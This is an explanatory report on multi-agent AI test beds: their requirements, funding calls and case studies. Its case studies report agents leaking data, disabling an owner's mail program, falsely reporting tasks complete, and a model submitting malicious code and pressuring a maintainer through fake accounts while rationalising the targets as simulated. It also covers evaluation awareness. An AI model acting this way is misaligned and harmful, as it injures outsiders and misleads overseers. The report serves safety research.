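# Real-world test beds for multi-agent AI and the requirements they must meet

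## What a multi-agent test bed is and what is asked of it

A multi-agent test bed is an environment in which several AI agents interact so that researchers can study what they do together. A small one might contain an online shop with a single used laptop in stock. A student has told a shopping agent to buy the laptop for at most €400, and a small firm has told another to get the same model by Friday. The shop's owner has told a third agent to sell at the highest price it can get. The seller's agent can tell each buyer's agent, truthfully or not, that the other has offered more. The buyers' agents can outbid each other, or agree that one of them will hold back. A researcher who wants to know how often the seller's agent bluffs, or how often the buyers' agents strike a deal, has to run all three together and observe them.

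An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, sending messages or taking other actions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The shop is a multi-principal system because its agents act for different principals, whose interests may conflict. A company that sets five coding agents to work on one program has a multi-agent system with a single principal. Most multi-agent systems in use today still have only one principal.

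One sale is little evidence, so the researcher makes copies of the shop, each with the same stock and rules and three fresh agents. Each copy is called a world, and agents in different worlds cannot affect one another. A run is one world operated from its starting state to its end.

### The working parts

An agent in a test bed is usually a language model plus a program that feeds the model observations and carries out the actions it chooses. The agents act in an environment, which holds state such as stock, prices, files and balances, and changes when an agent uses a tool. In *Terrarium* (2025), a framework for studying safety, privacy and security among language-model agents, the environment is an isolated simulator that takes in the agents' actions and returns an observation to each of them. The agents communicate through blackboards, which are shared message boards, and the researcher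 sets in advance which agents belong to which board. In the shop, each buyer's agent would share a board with the seller's agent. Another board for only the two buyers' agents would let them make a secret deal, and removing it would show how much such deals had mattered.

In most tests the principal is a paragraph of instructions, not a person. *Terrarium* gives the agents their own preferences, tools and private data but sets them a joint goal, so there is one correct measure of how well the group has done. This makes scoring reliable but leaves out the conflicting interests found in the shop. A higher price there is good for the owner and bad for the student, so no single number can measure how well the three agents did. A test bed for multi-principal systems needs a score for each principal and some account of which outcomes harm whom.

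The remaining parts are records and safeguards. Records list each message, tool call and change of state, with its time and the agent responsible. Without them, a researcher can see that the price rose but not why. Safeguards keep the agents' actions from affecting people outside the experiment. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a framework for testing how safely agents behave with real tools, runs its agent inside a container, a sealed-off compartment of the host computer. The agent has a working command line, file system, Python interpreter and web browser. The websites it visits are local copies of a file-sharing service, a code repository and an issue tracker, so a leaked document or harmful post does not reach anyone outside the experiment.

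### Why testing agents singly is not enough

The sale in the shop could go wrong even if each agent passed every test it took alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort such failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Conflict is a failure among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. They reach one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The report's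 example is GovSim, a benchmark in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models tested there kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, as when sellers who should compete settle on a high price. The report gives a historical example, algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market.

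The models in these experiments are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the gap between solo and joint performance also appears in CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks. Pairs of coding agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of agents working alone. The pairs used up to a fifth of their budget on messages to each other, which reduced clashes between them but did not raise their success rate.

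Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and greater ability may make them worse. Yet as of 2025, most published multi-agent evaluations measured miscoordination, and the few that measured collusion were largely party games such as Werewolf, whose rules require players to deceive. Lying well in Werewolf shows that an agent can keep a secret, but not whether it would fix prices for a shop.

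Single-agent tests are still somewhat useful for studying group failures, because many of those failures depend on skills that a solo task can measure, such as planning a deception. But these tests can't reproduce other agents' replies or the way small effects build up over hundreds of exchanges.

### From matrix games to live deployment

The simplest test environments are matrix games, in which each player picks one of a few moves and a table sets everyone's payoff. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither had. *CoopEval* tests language models on four such dilemmas and adds mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation: repeated play, reputations, a mediator to whom players can hand their decision, and contracts that attach payments to outcomes. Contracts and mediation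 worked best. Repeated play helped much less when the models faced changing partners. Games like these are inexpensive to run, and the score shows whether the players cooperated. But the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, warns in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that good behaviour in such simple settings is not enough reason to expect it in real ones.

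Researchers built richer games long before language models could play them. In the trading-agent competitions of the early 2000s, teams entered programs that bid against one another in simulated markets. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, object that such competitions seldom required agents to coordinate and gave all players equal power.

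Their Junior High Game has both. Players seek popularity, and in every round each has tokens to keep, give away or use to attack someone. In the version they studied, a kept token is worth 0.95 to its owner, a given token is worth 1.3 to the receiver, and a token spent on an attack moves up to 1.6 from victim to attacker. The game multiplies these amounts by the popularity of the player who uses the token, so popular players can help and hurt others more. Kept tokens also shield their owner from attack. The latest round counts for a fifth of each player's influence on the others, and earlier rounds count for the rest. Attacking therefore brings the largest gain in the short run, but everybody would become popular if everybody gave.

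Seven experienced human players did not reach that outcome. By the ninth round they had split into a group of four and a group of three. In the thirteenth, a member of the smaller group attacked. By the seventeenth, the larger group had left the smaller one powerless, and the winners then began to fall out among themselves. The method is attractive because the rules did not prescribe these events. But tokens stand in for everything that people or agents might do to one another, and a language-model agent with a browser and a bank account has many more options.

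Simulated societies replace the tokens with something closer to daily life. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) did this for agents trained by trial and error, and the software library Concordia does it for language models. Joon Sung Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023) made the format famous with a small virtual town of language-model agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulations with anywhere from a handful of agents to thousands, in which researchers assign no roles and look for conventions and norms that arise from conversation. *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how populations of agents develop ways of communicating. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the project.

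Many of these societies are meant for studying people, with language models standing in for human subjects. Safety researchers want to study the agents themselves. The same software can serve both purposes, but a simulated town whose residents behave implausibly has failed as sociology, while odd behaviour by a purchasing agent may be what a safety researcher needs to see.

In closed laboratories, such as *OpenAgentSafety* and CooperBench, agents do real work with real tools behind a barrier. Few of these laboratories are multi-principal systems in the full sense, as both examples show. CooperBench pairs agents as colleagues on one programming job. *OpenAgentSafety* tests one agent at a time and uses language models to play the other people in the scene. Each of these simulated people has its own goal, but they are closer to actors than to agents working for someone.

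Live deployment, where agents hold real accounts and deal with strangers, is the furthest from laboratory testing. Open-world evaluations, which judge agents on long tasks in real settings, come close to it. Experiments that give agents a few monitored connections to the outside world fall between the laboratory and full deployment. Researchers can also observe systems that companies already run. This yields a great deal of data, but researchers don't choose the conditions and can't rerun the same week with one rule changed. As tests get closer to live use, researchers have less need to argue that the results carry over, but they have more difficulty identifying what caused them.

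### The case for society-scale experiments, and the obstacles

Most work on AI safety concerns the properties of one agent, such as whether it is honest or follows instructions. But agents' effect on a society also depends on where people deploy them and how they interact afterwards. Theory covers part of this. A game theorist can prove that a rule concentrates power among idealised players, but such models leave out detail, and some effects appear only in systems too large and messy to solve on paper. Largely for this reason, armies have run wargames for more than a century, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks person by person. AI researchers have an advantage over both because they can experiment on the very systems they worry about. For instance, they could vary how firmly agents can commit to a promise and see whether everyone ends up better off, or make a minority of the agents more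 cooperative and see whether the majority exploits them.

Two possibilities weaken this argument. One AI system may become far more capable than all others, in which case its own properties would matter more than its dealings with weaker systems. Or capable agents that are loyal to their principals may settle their disputes by themselves, in which case the experiments would be a poor use of effort. Hammond and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second possibility, since agents that serve their principals faithfully will inherit the conflicts between those principals. The first is harder to dismiss, but it would have to be nearly certain to make the experiments pointless.

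The practical obstacles are considerable. Computing power is limited, so researchers can try only a few of the possible starting conditions and must guess at the rest. Access to the internet or to physical equipment makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous. A large population of agents produces more text than any staff can read, and if AI systems do the reading, someone has to check their work. Results may slightly change existing estimates without revealing any unforeseen danger. The hardest problem is that a short, simple experiment may be a poor guide to a long and complicated history, especially when companies keep adding new agents to the real world during testing. More money would help with the computing and the reading, but it is less clear that it would help with this last problem.

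### The published lists

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere could lead a project, but companies could join only as partners. Applications closed in August, and the funders promised decisions for autumn 2026. They do not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

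ARIA has named the first teams in its own programme, Scaling Trust, which is separate from the joint call. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has nearly £50 million in funding and will include an Arena, a competition in which agents and tools face open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks.

Test beds come first in the joint call's research agenda because the funders see no good way to compare progress on anything else without realistic and reproducible environments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* asks for environments that are scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. Fidelity is how closely the agents in a test behave like the frontier agents they represent. External validity is how far, and under what conditions, a result holds outside the test. The funders require builders to have a principled way to say when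 a simulation can be trusted, but they don't require it to be right about the world in general.

Skaggs and colleagues drew up their list two years earlier and for a different purpose, to study collective action. Collective action is work towards a common goal by individuals who do not share all their interests. The six properties on their list describe a society in which such work is hard. The table compares the two lists with the obstacles described above.

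| Subject | Funding call of June 2026 | Skaggs and colleagues (2024) | Obstacles to society-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Scalable: a realistic number of agents, with diverse tools and knowledge | Scalability: tens to hundreds of individuals | Computing power |
| Agents | High-fidelity: the behaviour of frontier agents, not coarse abstractions | – | – |
| Available actions | – | Large and flexible strategy space: unfamiliar situations, and ways to help or harm individuals and subgroups | Realistic access brings danger |
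| Relations among agents | – | Conflicting interests; high interdependence; power asymmetry | – |
| Change over time | – | Non-convergence: no permanent equilibrium and no strategy that always wins | Short tests, long histories |
| Use of results elsewhere | Externally valid: known conditions for trusting a result | – | Simple tests, complex world |
| Protection | Safe and secure: no risk of uncontrolled deployment | – | Realistic access brings danger |
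| Reading the results | – | – | More records than people can interpret; small updates |
| Comparison | Reproducible: different methods on equal terms | – | – |

The funders' criteria don't specify how the agents should relate to one another. On paper, a thousand faithful copies of frontier agents with no reason to deal with each other could meet all five. That reading is unlikely, since the funders also ask for economic constraints, communication channels and long periods of interaction in the surrounding text. Skaggs and colleagues are more exact about what makes a society difficult, but their list omits safety, records and repetition. That omission is reasonable for a game played for tokens, but would not be for agents with access to a shell and a network. Scalability was also more a property of their rules than of their experiments, which studied societies of about ten players.

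The funders' criteria also omit monitorability, meaning how far observers can record, attribute, interpret and, if necessary, stop what the agents do. The funders welcome tools for logging across many agents as a supplementary project, and Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* treats oversight as a separate research area, concerned with agent populations already deployed. A test bed needs monitorability from the first day, because an experimenter who cannot tell which agent started a price rise cannot explain the result.

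None of the three columns covers stakes. The safety requirement rules out an uncontrolled release, but it does not specify how much real money or how many real customers a well-contained experiment may involve. Neither published list requires results to be informative, although the funders do judge proposals on scientific rigour. A test bed could be realistic, large and perfectly repeatable and still give the same result whether or not the hypothesis was true.

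Seven requirements cover this ground:

- Realism and relevance: the tools, incentives, participants and timing match those of a setting that matters, and the agents behave like the ones at work there.
- Scale and scope: there are enough agents, enough variety among them and enough time for the behaviour in question to appear.
- Low-to-moderate stakes: the consequences for people are real, but small and reversible.
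- Containment: safeguards prevent the effects that the experimenters have not allowed.
- Monitorability: observers can record, attribute, interpret and, if need be, stop what the agents do.
- Informativeness: the result gives a reader good reason to change their mind about the question, and by how much.
- Reproducibility: others can repeat the study, get a compatible result and compare methods on equal terms.

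## Realism and relevance to real problems

A researcher could make the laptop shop more realistic in several independent ways. The agents could use a working shop website instead of a menu of text commands. One of the buyers' agents could act for a real student with €400 to spend. The shop's owner could gain or lose real money on the sale. Another customer could buy the laptop while the agents are still haggling. Strangers, some with bad intentions, could write to the agents. The agents could also be the same products that students and shops use, with the same memory and tools.

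These changes correspond to six components of realism: tools and interfaces, principals with real preferences, incentives, timing, other participants, and the agents themselves. A test bed can be more realistic in some components than in others, so calling it realistic is not very informative without naming the component.

### The components of realism

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways for builders to supply tools. The agent can call live services, which cost money and sometimes fail. A language model can make up the services' replies, which is cheap but less realistic. Or the agent can work on a snapshot of a real database, a compromise that keeps some of the difficulties of real use, such as broken chains of tools and unprompted events. These difficulties matter because agents developed on static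 screenshots of web pages tend to fail on live ones, where two buttons can look alike or a pop-up can cover the page.

Principals are harder to supply than tools. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, distinguish four ways to fill a human role: a real person, a recording of a real person's past decisions, a fixed set of rules, and a language-model agent that plays the person. They don't rank the four, since a test of approval procedures may need only a simple rule. But the choice can decide the result. A simulated customer who always cooperates makes the agent under test look reliable, and one who takes everything too literally makes it look weak. If customer and agent run on models from the same family, they may also share knowledge and biases. Researchers whose conclusion depends on simulated people should therefore compare the simulations with real people,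 or repeat the test with a different simulation and report whether the ranking of the agents changes.

Real money matters in a test bed because it makes the people the agents represent care about the outcome. An agent that sells an item for €400 does not keep the money, so the payment does not affect it directly. Its incentives come from its training and instructions. But a seller who loses a sale may rewrite those instructions or switch to another agent. Project Deal gave people a reason to care by having agents trade real goods.

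Most environments also pause while an agent decides what to do, so an agent can do well in them even if it would be too slow to make a single sale in a world that keeps changing. Huang and colleagues describe ARE, an environment that runs separate clocks for the agents and the world and treats other agents' actions as independent events. Emergence World, a simulated society, supplies live news and weather.

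Outside participants add misunderstandings that a script would leave out, because their replies give agents more to misread than a scripted yes or no would. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on different companies' models share goals, a group chat and access to real email. In one project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential recipients.

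Finally, a test should match the memory limits and run length of real agents, as well as their model. An agent in the Village has to condense its notes after every 40 actions, and after several rounds a note such as "I checked the document" may remain without the doubts first recorded with it. The agent then acts on a false memory, which other agents may copy. A ten-action test with the same model would miss this problem because it would end before the agent first condensed its notes.

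Realism is useful only for external validity, so which parts of a test bed must be realistic depends on the claim being tested. If language models replace real travellers in a test of a booking agent, the test can still show fairly well whether the agent waits for approval before paying, but it can't show whether travellers like the trips. Making every part realistic isn't a safe default, because it costs money and tests in live settings are hard to repeat.

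### Toy games and the properties of agents

A prisoner's dilemma played in text lacks nearly all of these components. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that cooperation in such a game is weak evidence about real settings, only partly because the game is so simple. Language models are also sensitive to wording. If a model cooperates when the payoffs are presented in a story about friends, but betrays its partner when the story is about business, the experiment has measured the effect of the story. The classic games are also so famous that models have almost certainly seen them in training. An agent may even cooperate only because it failed to notice that betrayal would benefit it. This would look like safe behaviour, but a more capable agent could notice the benefit and betray its partner. A model can also easily recognise a prisoner's dilemma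 as a test, because it resembles nothing that agents do at work.

The point about incompetence rests largely on research from 2024 and is now somewhat weaker. In a security test in July 2026, described below, a model showed that it could pursue a goal when it created fake accounts to pressure a stranger into accepting its code. Meanwhile, the point about recognising tests has become stronger.

The foundation proposes to study properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. One line of work would establish how a property affects what happens in a group. In GovSim's fishing and pasture experiments, for example, agents that considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did managed the resource more sustainably. The other line would measure to what extent a given agent has the property. The foundation's list covers basic motives such as altruism and spite, the ability to model oneself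 and others, communication and commitment, attitudes to norms, and strategic skill. For many of these, the foundation distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so.

In the laptop shop, this would mean testing whether the buyers' agents keep promises that go against their own interests across a hundred unrelated tasks, then using the results to predict whether they would stick to a secret deal. With so many tasks, odd wording in any one matters less. Some tasks can also look like ordinary work, which makes it harder for the agents to recognise the test.

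The approach depends on listing the right properties, and the foundation admits that a missing or badly defined property could make earlier results obsolete. Some properties also appear only in relation to other agents. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* mentions partiality towards certain partners, and a later version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, explicitly includes such relational properties. Testing whether an agent favours copies of itself, for example, requires both copies and other agents. So a programme of this kind still needs multi-agent test beds, though often small ones.

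Simple games also have the advantage of control. A researcher can change one payoff, keep everything else the same, and score the result without a judge. When two agents fail to agree in a long contract negotiation, they may have been unwilling to compromise or just bad at the arithmetic. The foundation concedes that complex scenarios make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. *CoopEval* could compare contracts with repeated play because its games held so much else fixed.

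The two positions are compatible if the games are used for a narrower purpose. The foundation accepts simulated scenarios for testing a prediction, such as that agents with certain properties will reach a certain outcome, but objects to using them to certify an agent. A matrix game can help show that a mechanism works for the reason its designer gave, but a shopkeeper deciding whether to trust a particular purchasing agent needs a test that more closely resembles the conditions in the shop.

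### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, went nearly to the other extreme. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files that persisted from day to day, and an unrestricted command line. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents over two weeks and were encouraged to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner, and could edit its own instructions. In many of the tests, the outcome depended on whether an agent could tell its owner from everybody else.

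Agents carried out most requests from people who had no authority over them, and one handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking. Another agent refused a direct request for an identity number, then disclosed it when asked for the whole message. One agent disabled its owner's mail program to protect a stranger's secret and reported the secret deleted, although the email was still in the online mailbox. Agents also started background processes with no end point and reported the job done. One agent spotted an impostor in a chat channel but accepted the same impostor in a new channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange.

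A few failures needed more than one agent. One agent had adopted a set of rules from an outsider, who could still edit them, and it shared the link to the rules with a second agent unprompted. This gave the outsider a possible route to the second agent too. Another agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a twin and posted its source code so that the two could compare.

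The agents also behaved safely in several cases. They refused to spread hidden malicious instructions to other agents, to forge the sender of an email, and to alter stored messages directly, though the agent in the last case had the technical means. One agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both. Some of these successes were shaky. Two agents correctly rejected an email in which someone posing as their owner said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked by sending a question to the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. The agent that had received the warning promised to be more careful, but the researchers found no record of the promise in its memory files.

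Case studies of this kind can show that a failure is possible, and one clear example is enough to refute the claim that agents with this set-up obey only their owners. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often the failures occur, and their records would not allow it, because they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. For example, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. The two models can't be ranked either, because they ran on different servers, for different owners, and faced different tests. Shapira and colleagues argue that individual failures compound when agents interact. Their cases show that this can happen, but not how much interaction added, because the study had no matching group of agents working alone.

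The study's realism is just as mixed. The email, chat and files were real, and so were the people applying pressure. But OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people use one agent or giving untrusted people direct access to its chat channels, and the set-up went against this advice. Many owners may ignore it too, though the study has no evidence on how many. People also started most of the agents' actions. A timer woke the agents every half hour, and they could schedule jobs for themselves, but they rarely used either without being told to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what a group of agents does when left alone.

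### Declaring what is real

A study's realism is easier to judge when its designers state which parts were real. Wang and colleagues built their method, the agentic living lab, around such a statement, which covers the people, data, business process, numerical parameters and outcomes. People may range from invented characters to active participants, data from synthetic to live, and outcomes from simulated results to ones an institution has accepted. A separate entry records what form each object takes in the test. A factory study might combine a real planner, a read-only connection to the company's actual records, a simulated machine and one physical robot.

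Wang and colleagues decline to combine these entries into a single realism score. A study may use physical equipment, involve actual customers, or check its results against what happened in the business, and each of these supports a different claim. A study with a real robot and an invented customer can support conclusions about the robot's movements, but not about whether customers would accept the service.

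When researchers change something between two versions of a test, they must also list how the change affects timing, what the agents can observe, authority, safety and hidden variables. For each item, they decide before interpreting the comparison whether the results are still comparable, comparable with a caveat, or no longer comparable. For instance, replacing a rule-based machine with a physical simulation introduces new delays and new ways to fail, so if the agent then does worse, researchers can't assume that the agent is the cause.

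The following table applies the approach, using the six components, to *Agents of Chaos* and the AI Village.

| Component | *Agents of Chaos* | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and interfaces | Real email, chat and command line on isolated virtual machines | Real email, group chat, shared documents and virtual computers |
| Principals | Researchers owned the agents; one agent served a fictional owner | Organisers usually set the goals; agents sometimes chose their own |
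| Incentives | Owners could lose a working set-up; some of the sensitive data was invented | Varied by project; one raised money for Doctors Without Borders |
| Timing | Agents ran day and night for two weeks | Eight hours a day, with one to three weeks for each goal |
| Other participants | Twenty researchers, many of them trying to cause failures | Outside organisations and members of the public |
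| Agents | Six agents on two models | 27 agents on models from several companies |

Both have realistic tools, but neither has ordinary people with conflicting interests who each rely on an agent to get a good deal, which is what the laptop shop needs most. The real email accounts give little reason to think the findings apply to bargaining.

A declaration doesn't make a study valid, because researchers can misjudge how well their simulated customers match real ones, and the people who classify a change as harmless also want to publish the comparison. The travel and factory cases Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the method are constructed, and there is no evidence yet that studies which follow the method predict real outcomes better than studies which don't. For now, its main benefit is making overclaims easier to spot.

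### When agents recognise the test

All of this assumes that agents behave in a test as they would elsewhere, which may not be true of a model that detects the test. If it infers that the people in the scene are simulated, it may do things to them that it would not do to real people, and the test then overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model infers that its conduct is being checked and behaves better than usual, as it may. Researchers call the first condition simulation awareness and the second evaluation awareness.

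Much of the best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm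 resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They replayed the episode in a simulator with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so researchers can change what an agent knows by editing the summary. The team took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, and let it work for up to 50 turns per run. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

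After about four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked frequently in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

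Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect, without direct evidence, that training rewards it because it helps models finish tasks. If they are right, a model may sometimes say that its world is simulated as an excuse to continue.

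The team also ran eight models through 100 invented security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at noticing that they were being tested.

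GPT-5.5's score of zero is doubtful for a different reason. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was that the attack looked impractical. If fake accounts had been easier to create in the environment, there might have been more attacks. So the score depends as much on how realistic the obstacles are as on how realistic the victims are.

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the main replay results. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. The same doubt applies less strongly to the other models, since even the "real" maintainer in the replay was simulated. The study also relies heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers,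 which may not reflect what drives their behaviour, and it covers only security challenges.

A model can also be told that a real setting is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated, because models also mistake real settings for simulated ones. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised an alignment test deserves much less weight.

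In a multi-agent test bed, if one buyer's agent remarks that the shop looks staged, the remark can influence every other agent in the same world. Researchers therefore need to search the agents' messages as well as their private reasoning, and to report how many worlds contained such a remark. More realistic worlds should make these remarks rarer, but the most capable models will probably be the hardest to fool.

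### Relevance

A realistic test bed can still be useless. To be relevant, it must produce results that could change someone's decision. It helps to identify that decision, who makes it, and which results would change it before the first run, because knowing the results could bias the answers. Wang and colleagues similarly require an experiment to specify in advance its comparisons and the findings that would count against its hypothesis.

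*Agents of Chaos* is useful for some decisions. The US standards body NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with identity and authorisation among its priorities. For an engineer writing an identity standard, a single impostor who succeeds by opening a new channel is enough to show that a display name can't prove identity. The study is less useful to an insurer setting a premium for companies that use agents, because the insurer needs to know how often such incidents happen, and examples can't show that, however many there are.

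In the AISI replay, 16 clarifications made no difference, which is a strong reason for laboratories not to keep live internet access and rely on telling the model which people are real. The replay provides weaker evidence for a company deciding whether to release a newer model. If a model makes no attacks but often suspects a test, the company should not base its decision on that score alone. A better next step would be a test that the model is less likely to recognise.

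Some decisions are about rules rather than agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that some properties of agents may be too profitable for regulators to keep out of the market. Strategic skill and persuasiveness are plausible examples.

Experiments on agents with such properties should compare safeguards that could limit the harm once the agents are in use, instead of grading the agents.

The owner of an online marketplace faces a choice of this kind when deciding whether to let buyers' agents message one another privately. The laptop shop could inform that choice if the researcher ran it with and without the private channel, and the owner stated beforehand how large a fall in sellers' income would justify closing the channel. The buyers' budgets, the agents' ability to make and keep a deal, and the sellers' freedom to respond would have to be close to those in the real market, but the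 website would not need to look polished.

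## Scale in numbers, variety and time

A researcher could enlarge the laptop shop in four ways. Adding buyers and sellers would raise the number of agents. Running the agents on different models, or giving them different roles, would add variety. Keeping the shop open for a month instead of an afternoon would extend its duration. Giving the agents reviews, refunds and bank accounts to work with would widen its scope, meaning the range of tasks and tools.

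A test bed needs numbers, variety and time, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Sellers can't fix prices together if there is only one of them, however long the shop stays open. A test with a hundred buyers on the same model can't show whether one company's agents take advantage of another's. Reputations need many sales to form, and buyers can't threaten to leave a bad review if the shop doesn't have reviews.

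### More agents

A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents have 45 pairs and 80 have 3,160, so eight times as many agents means about 70 times as many relationships that could go wrong. The number of possible trios grows faster, from 120 to 82,160. These are upper limits, because although every agent on a shared message board can affect every other, most residents of a simulated city never meet.

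In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents and held nearly everything else fixed. The agents play a naming game in which two of them, drawn at random, each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, yet nearly every group settled on a single word.

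Groups did not always choose the word their members preferred at the start. Given the pair "straight" and "gay", single agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight". Groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", but smaller groups did not. Larger groups were more predictable, until at some size every run ended with the same word. That size was two agents for one pair of words, but for another pair, on a different model, chance still affected the result in groups of up to about 10,000. The models are old and the game is tiny, but a test with five Llama agents would have given the wrong direction for a group of fifty, and the population needed for a reliable test could be far larger for one pair of words than for another.

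Some effects of group size come from the longer prompts that large groups produce. In a related game, each agent reads a list of its peers' opinions and then states its own. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimated that groups stop reaching consensus at roughly 900 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,600 on Llama 3.3, but found no limit for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4o's limit disappeared when Itkin gave it a count of the opinions as well as the list. The model had been bad at spotting a narrow majority in a long list. Researchers who find that a large group behaves differently should check whether the number of agents or the length of the prompt is responsible.

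### Swarms that build software

The agents in these games do almost nothing except make choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that did real work, building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. The researchers compared five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview. They also tried three prompts, but the choice of prompt made little difference. One told the agents to form teams, one prescribed the types of team, and one put a "CEO" agent in charge of assignments.

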